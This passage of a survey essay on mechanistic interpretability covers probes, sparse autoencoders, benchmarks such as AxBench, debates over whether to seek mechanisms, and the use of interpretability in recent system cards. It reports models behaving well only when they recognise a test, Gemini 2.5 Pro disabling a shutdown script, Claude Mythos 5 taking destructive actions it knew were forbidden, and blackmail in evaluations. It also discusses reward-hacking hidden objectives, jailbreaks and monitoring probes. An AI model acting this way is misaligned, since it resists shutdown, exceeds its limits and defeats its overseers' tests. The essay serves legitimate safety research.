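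Philosophy was therefore unnecessary for the discovery, though it might have sped up later work. Someone who expected redundancy would have ablated components in groups from the start. Gong and colleagues' 2026 procedure for finding backups needs only repeated ablations, so a team could have tried it in 2022. This suggests a delay, but reading philosophy may not have prevented it, since Wang and colleagues already knew that GPT-2 small had backups.

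Williams and colleagues give better examples, in which philosophers changed an experiment. Several teams had trained probes to tell true statements from false ones and described the result as a model's beliefs. The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann found that the probes generalised badly, and argued that a state which carries information is a belief only if the system uses it to guide its behaviour. Marks and Tegmark then built new datasets to address the poor generalisation, and intervened on the model's activations to test whether changing them affected its answers.

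The other example concerns introspection. Early studies asked models questions about themselves and counted the correct answers. But a model can answer such questions correctly from general knowledge about language models. The philosopher Robert Long proposed controlling for this in 2023, and a collaboration with interpretability researchers followed. The collaborators trained a second model on the outputs of a first model and asked both to predict the first model's behaviour. If the first model predicts better, it seems to have some access to itself that the second lacks.

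Williams and colleagues chose these examples to make their case, so they cannot show how often philosophy helps. The examples also concern belief and introspection, which philosophers have spent a long time defining. It is harder to find a case where philosophers would have saved circuit researchers a lot of work.

### Controls for probes and autoencoders

The argument is strongest when it concerns controls. In 2018 and 2019, NLP researchers found that some probing methods seemed to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones. Hewitt and Liang's control, a probe trained on random labels, dates from the same period. In vision, Adebayo and colleagues showed in 2018 that some saliency maps still looked plausible after they randomised the model's weights. Anyone who knew this work could easily test a new method by running it on an untrained network.

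Heap and colleagues ran such a test on sparse autoencoders in 2025, more than a year after the method became popular. They found that features from random networks could score about as well for interpretability as features from trained networks. Korznikov and colleagues then found that partly random autoencoders did nearly as well as fully trained ones.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Parts of its brain appeared to respond because the standard analysis they used tested a great many regions without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5% threshold, about ten of every 200 unrelated measurements will look significant by chance.

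The 2025 paper repeats the demonstration on a language model. It runs BERT, an early transformer, with random weights on 300 sentences from film reviews. Some of the activations correlate with whether a review is positive or negative, but most of these weak correlations would not remain significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons. A probe trained on the activations also predicts the sentiment better than chance. This result is harder to dismiss, because even a random network passes on information about which words it received, and a word like "wonderful" is a good clue that a review is positive.

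Results from a trained network should therefore be compared with results from a random network rather than with chance. For example, if a probe is right 70% of the time on a trained network and 65% on a random one (invented figures), training accounts for at most five percentage points of its accuracy, not the full twenty above the 50% expected by chance. When the paper makes this comparison systematically for probes, some findings disappear and many of the remaining effects become much smaller. The paper credits early work on probing with the idea for this comparison.

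NLP researchers took two or three years to learn this lesson about their own probes. The people who developed sparse autoencoders took nearly as long, although the work on probes was already published. An earlier test would have shown sooner that a feature with a sensible label is weak evidence about what a model has learned, though it would not have fixed the method.

### AxBench

The newer community could also have borrowed the habit of comparing new methods with simple alternatives. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for two uses of sparse autoencoders: detecting a concept in text, and steering a model, which means changing its activations so that its answers include the concept. They tested two layers in each of two sizes of Google's Gemma 2, using 500 concepts per layer sampled from a public list of autoencoder features.

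To test steering, they gave the model ordinary instructions while pushing it towards a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Another language model then rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept (c), followed the instruction (i) and was fluent (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. If any rating is 0, the score is also 0, so a fluent and helpful answer that never mentions the bridge scores 0.

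One of the simple alternatives was difference in means. It needs only a set of labelled examples, 144 per concept in this study:

w = average activation with the concept − average activation without it

The researcher steers the model by adding a multiple of w to its activations, and detects the concept by measuring how far the activations point in the direction of w. In the table, a detection score of 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect.

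| Method | Steering | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, which finetunes a small set of added weights | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1, the team's own method | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Autoencoder feature | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Counting words | – | 0.914 |

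Asking the model to mention the concept worked more than five times as well as using the autoencoder feature. Difference in means beat the autoencoder on both tests and takes far fewer resources to set up. Even counting words did better at detection, though partly because the test examples were written by a language model, which tends to use predictable words.

This result mainly supports including baselines, whichever community they come from. It does not show that old methods are better than new ones. The linear probe, a standard tool of NLP interpretability, was excellent at detection but worse than the autoencoder at steering. Prompting performed best, but it reveals nothing about a model's internals. Wu and colleagues credit difference in means to a 2024 paper by Marks and Tegmark, although NLP researchers had been adding and subtracting word vectors since 2013.

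A program had labelled the autoencoders' features, and its labels tend to describe individual words instead of broader ideas. Wu and colleagues accept that this explains at least part of the autoencoders' poor performance. Using labelled examples to choose features raised detection to the level of the other methods but did not improve steering.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) offered a partial rebuttal in *Steering LLMs?*. They labelled features using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their own posts. For example, they labelled a feature "baseball" if it was active on most posts with that tag and on few others. After discarding rare tags and features with little influence on the output, they kept the 50 best matches from each site. For several sites, steering with these features worked about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*, though not as well as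 prompting. Omitting the filter for influence on the output made only a modest difference, so better labels seem to account for most of the gain.

The comparison with LoRA favours autoencoders, because Jørgensen and Hansen tested concepts for which they had found a good feature, whereas the LoRA result comes from the original list. Prompting also did better with their simpler labels. They have shown that some autoencoder features work well for steering, but someone who wants to steer a model towards a particular concept still can't count on finding a feature for it.

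*AxBench* appeared in January 2025, after a year or more of intense work on autoencoders. If a similar comparison had been available earlier, researchers would probably have moved some of that effort to methods that need less compute, at least for steering towards concepts they could name in advance.

### The other side of the ledger

Some of the newer community's results were also new to NLP researchers. They had already described individual attention heads with predictable behaviour, but the work on induction heads explained how pairs of heads in different layers work together. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that this work excited NLP researchers too.

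They also credit the newcomers with the field's popularity. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, has brought in people from outside machine learning since 2021. People who make the missed-opportunities argument tend to assume that the same researchers would have done the same work, but better informed. Some of them might never have joined a field that required them to read a decade of papers on grammar first. If so, the extra researchers may have partly made up for the work duplicated because of the separation, though nobody knows how the two compare.

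The two communities overlooked each other. Many NLP researchers did not know that a second community was growing on the forums, and the newcomers may have taken the researchers' absence for lack of interest. ACL's rules on sharing papers before review also deterred some people from submitting to its conferences until ACL changed the rules in 2024. Opportunities in philosophy were limited too because, as Williams and colleagues concede, many philosophers still lack the technical knowledge to contribute.

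The older methods had also had failures. Researchers hoped to read meaning from the geometry of word embeddings, then found that the geometry depended heavily on how common each word was. They argued for years over whether attention maps explain a model's decisions. As Mueller and colleagues note, probing studies lacked consistent baselines and often did not test their claims causally. A newcomer in 2021 who read all of this work would have found useful warnings but no settled method to adopt.

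### Contact since 2025

When Saphra and Wiegreffe presented their paper in late 2024, they still wrote in their slides that mechanistic interpretability researchers rarely attended ACL conferences or BlackboxNLP, "despite outreach". The signs since then are more encouraging. BlackboxNLP hosted the 2025 competition based on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. NLP researchers including Belinkov have studied how to choose autoencoder features for steering, and Jørgensen and Hansen used that method as a filter. *AxBench* acknowledges Nanda's advice on selecting features. Mueller and colleagues' survey, which has an author at Anthropic, appeared in 2026 in *Computational Linguistics*, a leading NLP journal.

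In November 2026, Barez and colleagues wrote that once-scattered communities had "increasingly converged" under the term mechanistic interpretability. Their team includes Saphra and others with a background in NLP, and their history of the field begins decades before 2020. Such a team is likely to find convergence, but its membership is also some evidence that the communities have converged.

Mechanistic interpretability and NLP research have also come to share methods. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a review of research on what language models know about syntax, examined 140 papers that it classed as mechanistic. It counted more than 80 methods, and the two most common were probing and behavioural tests, both long established in NLP. Syntax is a traditional NLP subject, so this result partly reflects who works on it. Other methods might be more common in papers about deception or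 refusal.

Williams and colleagues find that philosophers increasingly study mechanistic interpretability, while few interpretability papers draw on philosophy. They recommend joint supervision of students, philosophers in residence at interpretability labs, and reviewers with philosophical training at machine learning conferences. They suggest that researchers with little time start with applied papers that already turn philosophical ideas into experiments.

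## Whether research should aim at mechanisms

Better contact with philosophy and statistics would help researchers find mechanisms, but some critics doubt that they should be looking for them at all. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue as follows:

1. Large neural networks are complex systems, in which huge numbers of parts interact through many weak, non-linear connections.
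2. Scientists can rarely explain such systems by starting from the smallest parts, so they study higher-level patterns instead.
3. An explanation short enough for a person to grasp would leave out unusual cases, where many of the risks arise.
4. More than a decade of research has produced almost nothing of practical use.
5. Researchers should therefore put less effort into mechanisms and more into the higher-level properties of models.

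Hendrycks and Hiscott would let some mechanistic work continue, but they want laboratories and funders to spend less on it and to plan as if it will fail.

### Weather, brains and networks

Neural networks do look like complex systems. Backup heads respond when researchers ablate other heads, and the answer to a single arithmetic problem can depend on hundreds of neurons in each of several layers. Hendrycks and Hiscott add that models often keep most of their behaviour when researchers remove entire layers, and conclude that the organisation of the parts matters more than any part in isolation. But the new mechanists also say that a mechanism consists of organised parts, so researchers can accept this conclusion and still look for mechanisms, though it gives them reason to distrust lists of important components.

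The claim that complex systems are hard to explain by their parts depends on comparisons with weather and brains. Meteorologists don't need to trace individual air molecules, because the molecules are nearly interchangeable and averages such as temperature and pressure keep most of what matters for a forecast. The attention heads of GPT-2 small are not interchangeable, so an average over a name mover head and a previous token head would describe neither. Forecasters also still use causal explanations by parts, though the parts are much larger than molecules. Their programs divide the atmosphere into cells and calculate how the air in each cell affects its neighbours.

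Brains are a closer comparison because their parts specialise. Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that few psychologists explain a person's behaviour by adding up the contributions of neurons. But psychologists can't record every neuron or replay a decision with one neuron changed, whereas anyone with a model's weights can do both in the model. Potts (2025), a Stanford linguist and computer scientist who has worked on causal abstraction, makes a similar reply in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. He says networks should be easier to understand than living things because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built, and biologists have not given up on understanding living things.

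This is a good answer to the comparison with brains, but choosing between explanations is still hard even when exact interventions make evidence easy to gather. Méloux and colleagues had complete access to a network with six hidden neurons and still found tens of thousands of interpretations that fitted it. A model in use is also less of a closed system than Potts suggests, because the surrounding software adds randomness and lets the model respond to web pages and other programs.

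### Short explanations and unusual cases

Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that the weights of today's advanced models fill terabytes, while a paragraph takes up less than a kilobyte, about a billionth as much. If a paragraph could capture everything a model does, they argue, engineers could probably have built something far simpler.

That is convincing for an explanation of a whole model. But most researchers try to explain one behaviour at a time, and a paragraph can be enough when a short rule generates the behaviour, as with addition on a clock. Other behaviours may have no such rule. Hendrycks and Hiscott quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, as saying in 2018 that if simple rules could determine whether an image contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved long ago.

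The worry about unusual cases is also fair. The circuit for indirect object identification did worst on sentences about kisses and necklaces, which its discoverers had no reason to single out. But the same worry applies just as much to representation engineering, the alternative that Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend. Like difference in means, it finds a direction that separates contrasting examples, such as honest and dishonest answers, and steers the model along it. Hendrycks and Hiscott report using such methods to make models more honest and to remove dangerous knowledge. In GPT-2 small, a direction is a list of 768 numbers, which is a very short summary of honesty and could easily miss an unusual kind of lie.

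Representation engineering also intervenes on a model's intermediate representations, so it meets most of Saphra and Wiegreffe's narrow technical definition. To that extent, the disagreement is about which units to study and whether researchers must also explain how a direction gets its value and how later layers use it.

### The record so far

Hendrycks and Hiscott support their claim about poor results with five examples.

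| Method | What went wrong | Did it look for causes inside the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Images that strongly activate a neuron, from 2015 | Many neurons respond to unrelated things, and typical images are hard to interpret | No |
| Saliency maps | Some maps hardly change when researchers randomise layers of the model | No |
| Sentences that activate a neuron in BERT, 2021 | The pattern vanished on a second dataset | No |
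| A circuit in the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, 2023 | It took months to find, and did worse after a small change in the task's format | Yes |
| Sparse autoencoders | A simpler method was better at detecting harmful requests | Only when researchers also intervened |

Three of the five describe what a neuron or a prediction responds to, without testing causes inside the model. Their failure is a poor reason to expect causal methods to fail, although it justifies caution about the next exciting technique. The Chinchilla study is a better reason to doubt causal methods, because it looked for a mechanism and found only part of one.

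The autoencoder example comes from Google DeepMind, where Hendrycks and Hiscott write that researchers deprioritised sparse autoencoders in March 2025. A newsletter version of their essay says this of mechanistic interpretability as a whole, which is not what the researchers said. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind wrote that they were deprioritising fundamental research on autoencoders "for the moment" and would keep using them as a tool. They planned other work on model internals, such as studying models deliberately trained to deceive.

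Their decision followed an experiment on detecting harmful intent in users' requests. The team trained probes on Gemma 2 9B, using 4,046 requests, some of them disguised by "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. They then tested the probes on 3,850 requests from other datasets, with new jailbreaks. An ordinary linear probe on the activations was almost perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A probe that used a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training examples. With about 20 features it could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new data. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed about half of the gap.

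The team had expected the opposite, because a probe restricted to a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns. Autoencoders did help them find such patterns in their own data, for example that requests from one source tended to end in brackets. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods could do this about as well. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) reconciles the good and bad results by arguing that autoencoders are weak at acting on concepts the researcher already has in mind but powerful for discovering new ones. The experiment on harmful intent fits this argument, since the team already knew which concept it wanted to detect.

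In 2023, the *Toward Transparent AI* coauthor who accused the safety community of reinventing older work also accused it of cherry-picking. Papers showed generated images for neurons that were easy to describe, while the images for randomly chosen neurons were much less clear. People predicted a neuron's response better after seeing ordinary photographs that activated it than after seeing the generated images. Researchers also chose toy tasks with obvious solutions, which made the mechanism easy to guess, and relied on human experts to guess it. Neither would be possible for the failures that matter in practice, because engineers use neural networks precisely for problems whose solutions nobody can write down.

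The critic wanted benchmarks that test whether an interpretability tool helps people predict a model's behaviour on new inputs, control the model, or replace it with a simpler program. He exempted the work on curve detectors and modular addition, which he thought was thorough enough to leave little doubt, and he accepted that exploratory research on small models should continue as long as it didn't make up most of the field. By 2025 researchers had built several of the benchmarks he wanted, including the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark and *AxBench*. On *AxBench*, simpler methods beat sparse autoencoders, which partly supports his criticism.

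Potts thinks "almost nothing" is unfair. He says that the discovery of induction heads led to better designs for an alternative to the transformer, and that careful study of how transformers represent word order helped make today's long inputs possible. But he counts free-form analysis of almost any kind as interpretability, and by that standard any improvement to neural networks would seem to count as a success for the field. The induction heads example is more relevant, since it began with a mechanism.

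### The pragmatic position

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which the company's mechanistic interpretability team published in late 2025, goes further than the earlier statement about autoencoders. The team had given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. It now judges a method by whether it helps to solve a problem, whether or not anyone learns the mechanism. A project following this approach has three steps:

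1. Choose a goal that would help make advanced AI safe, such as stopping models from behaving differently during tests.
2. Choose a "proxy task", a measurable task on a current model that tracks progress towards the goal.
3. Try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning or training a probe. Develop new methods only if these fail.

The team's main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by researchers at Anthropic. On Anthropic's existing tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, but the model had also become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it recognised one. Without knowing how the model recognises a test, the researchers made a steering vector for this recognition from a single pair of contrasting prompts. When they subtracted the vector from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. Sparse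 autoencoders did no better than this simple vector.

In another case, Google DeepMind's researchers investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down while it still had maths problems to solve. They read the model's reasoning and found confusion about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. Tracing circuits in such a large model would have taken a lot of work, and the team already had the explanation it needed.

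Their own work on autoencoders is a cautionary example. For much of 2024 they tried to improve how accurately an autoencoder could reconstruct activations with a few features. Since nobody knew how accurate the reconstruction needed to be, the scores were little help in judging whether the method was useful. They learned more by testing it on tasks such as detecting harmful intent.

Google DeepMind's position is more moderate than Hendrycks and Hiscott's. It calls ambitious reverse-engineering "one bet among several" and would welcome a complicated method that worked. But its researchers want to judge that work by results on tasks too, and they hold studies of toy models and GPT-2 small to a higher standard because the findings may not apply to advanced models. Most of the circuits in the literature come from such small models. The higher standard is reasonable for someone choosing a project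 to make next year's models safer. It is less reasonable for someone testing whether an explanation is true, because researchers can check explanations far more completely in small models.

Some readers objected that the plan leaves too little room for curiosity. One commenter on *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict the uses of their theories before inventing them. Others answered that most progress comes in small steps. The team allows open-ended exploration, but recommends setting a time limit, ideally about two weeks, and then looking for a task that tests the findings. The Anthropic team says its Sonnet 4.5 work began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Jack Lindsey, who leads that team, finds measurable tasks helpful for checking a result at the end but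 not particularly helpful along the way. The Sonnet 4.5 work is the best example of the pragmatic position, and it owes a good deal to curiosity, although it didn't require a complete mechanism.

### When success on a proxy carries over

A proxy task is useful only if success on it is evidence of success at the real goal. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model lies in 100 test cases and admits it in its written reasoning in 95 of them. A detector that recognises only such admissions will catch 95% of the lies. If a later model admits only 5 of every 100 lies, the same detector will catch 5%. Google DeepMind's researchers give a similar warning about lie detectors, and advise people to keep looking for ways in which a method could succeed on the proxy but fail at the goal.

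Joshi and colleagues reply that this advice assumes what the pragmatic approach hopes to avoid. Success on a proxy supports a wider conclusion only if researchers can rule out explanations of that success under which the method would fail on the real problem. In the example, the researcher would have to show that the detector doesn't rely on admissions, which means learning something about why the method works. Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state in advance which conditions must hold for it to keep working.

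In the Sonnet 4.5 result, some of the 8% could be a side effect of steering instead of behaviour that the model had been hiding, because subtracting a vector can disturb a model in many ways. Google DeepMind calls this a core difficulty. It also reports that several vectors completely stopped the model from mentioning that it might be in a test, yet did not make it resort to blackmail, one of the behaviours under study. Researchers who only counted such mentions could not have told these vectors apart from the ones that changed the behaviour. To decide which vector removes only the recognition of tests, they need at least a partial causal account of how that recognition affects the model's choices.

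However, the probe for harmful intent worked on new jailbreaks although nobody knew the mechanism behind it. Testing on deliberately different data can therefore provide some of the assurance that Joshi and colleagues want, with much less work. Such tests cover only the differences that researchers think of, and they can't include models that don't exist yet. A mechanism found in today's model may not carry over to the next one either, since that model may do the same task differently. Knowing the mechanism helps mainly because researchers then know what to check again.

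### The case for an "MRI for AI"

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the best-known defence of the ambitious goal in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He wants a check-up for AI models, something like a brain scan, that is highly likely to find a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. He would bet strongly that this will be possible within five to ten years, and set Anthropic the goal of being able to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

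He mainly argues that observing behaviour cannot settle whether a model is deceitful. Asking a model about its intentions is like asking people whether they are terrorists: the answer may be informative, but nobody should rely on it. He also argues that developers can find jailbreaks only by trial and error as long as they can't see what dangerous knowledge a model has and how a prompt might release it. If they could look inside the model, they might be able to block whole classes of jailbreaks at once.

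These are good reasons to want access to a model's internals, and tests that models recognise have since become a practical problem. But these reasons don't show that complete reverse-engineering will succeed. Amodei reports that Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but he thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. If so, the 30 million are at most 3% of the total, and nobody has yet worked out how they interact.

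The kind of scan Amodei describes may not require knowledge of mechanisms. A doctor can find a tumour in an MRI image without knowing how the patient thinks. Hendrycks and Hiscott make this point against Amodei, noting that such scans show which regions of a brain are active but cannot follow a thought from neuron to neuron. A good enough set of probes might provide what he describes. But doctors learned to read scans from patients whose illness they could confirm by other means, and there are few confirmed cases of a model that developed a deceptive goal by itself.

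Potts defends interpretability research while conceding more than Amodei does. In August 2025 he wrote that he still had no example of interpretability making AI safer. When a version of GPT-4o began flattering users excessively, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the training and the instructions. As far as the public knows, neither step involved analysing circuits. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would rely for now on large teams trying to make the model misbehave. He would invest in interpretability for the longer term, because he expects those tests to break down as models do more important work and people have more to gain from misusing them.

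He also reminds discouraged researchers that number theory seemed useless until modern encryption. The example is encouraging but weak evidence, because people rarely count the obscure fields that stayed obscure. His argument about tests breaking down is stronger, and events have supported it.

### Looking for a hidden objective

Detecting a hidden objective is a good problem for comparing these positions because all sides consider it important. In an exercise at Anthropic, a red team deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and several blue teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, and Amodei reports that some of them used interpretability tools productively. Searching the training data by meaning was also effective, so the exercise doesn't show that finding the flaw required looking inside the model. The teams also knew that the model had a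 flaw, which an auditor of an ordinary model does not know.

Suppose a model has learned to get high scores from whatever program grades its work, even by cheating. Researchers could investigate this with a behavioural test, a probe or a causal account of the mechanism.

| Evidence | What a good result establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural test | The model rarely or never cheats in situations like those tested | Whether it behaves differently when it doesn't recognise a test |
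| Probe | The activations contain a signal that goes with cheating in the labelled examples | Whether the signal affects the model's choices, and whether it appears with other kinds of cheating |
| Causal account | How information about the grader leads to cheating, and which changes would prevent it | Whether the model has another route to the same behaviour, or another hidden objective |

Behavioural tests can give precise results if the model behaves the same way in tests as in other work. A model that cheated in one case out of every thousand would get through 3,000 independent tests without being caught only about 5% of the time, so passing all of them is good evidence that the rate is lower. But if the model recognises tests and behaves well for that reason, 3,000 clean results are very little evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

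OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. Transformer, a newsletter about AI, quotes the testing company Apollo, which found that the model recognised tests so often that its low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment.

A probe takes little compute to run, so it can monitor every conversation in real use. But if cheating is rare, most of the probe's flags may be wrong. For example, if the model cheats in 1,000 of a million conversations, a probe that catches 99% of these cases and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag 990 real cases and 9,990 innocent ones, so only about one flag in eleven is right. The probe can still be useful if someone checks its flags by other means. Training it also requires examples of cheating, and a probe trained on a planted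 objective may miss one that arose naturally.

To give a causal account, investigators would have to find where the model represents what the grader rewards and show how that representation changes the model's actions. They could patch in the representation from a task where the grader rewards something else and predict what the model will do. If the prediction held on unfamiliar tasks, they would have good reason to think they had found the objective itself, and they might be able to say which situations would trigger it. They would still need to check for other mechanisms in the model that can produce the same behaviour.

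Published circuits explain much simpler behaviour than this, usually the choice of a single token, so behavioural tests and probes are the realistic options for an audit next month. When the results are hard to interpret, a partial causal account can still help, for instance by showing whether a signal found by a probe makes the model more likely to cheat.

### Interpretability in recent system cards

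In February 2026, Anthropic published a system card describing how it tested its new model, Claude Opus 4.6. The card includes experiments with attribution graphs, autoencoder features and "activation oracles", which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Anthropic presents all three as practical tools for investigating behaviour, which is close to how Google DeepMind wants people to use them.

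By June, this kind of work had produced a finding that would have been hard to get from behaviour alone. Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and Anthropic reports that its interpretability analyses indicate the model was aware that these actions were transgressive. This matters in practice because clearer instructions, which stopped Gemini 2.5 Pro from resisting shutdown, may not be enough for a model that already represents an action as forbidden and takes it anyway. The strength of this evidence depends on whether the researchers only detected the awareness or also changed it to see what the model would do.

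Companies have also used steering to control models they sell. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the education site DeepLearning.AI, the system card for Claude Fable 5 listed steering vectors among the methods for making the model less helpful with requests related to building highly capable AI. Users were not told when this happened, and Anthropic later modified the restriction. A method like this has to change the output reliably, but using it doesn't require an explanation of how the model designs an AI system.

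For the Claude Mythos 5.2 card, from later in 2026, an automated investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts of the model's behavioural audits, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10 for awareness of being in a test. A score of 6 or more means that the internal evidence connects this awareness to a particular choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In the forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the card gives little or no estimate of the size or direction of this awareness's effect on the model's behaviour. Readers therefore can't tell how far to adjust their confidence in the other results.

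The score is a judge's reading of the internal evidence, and an intervention would better test whether the awareness caused the choice. Researchers could run the same scenarios with and without the representation of being in a test, as they did with Sonnet 4.5, and compare how often the model misbehaves. They could also subtract random vectors of the same length, to help separate the effect of the awareness from the general disturbance of steering. This would measure how much recognising a test changes the model's behaviour, though it wouldn't explain how the model recognises one.
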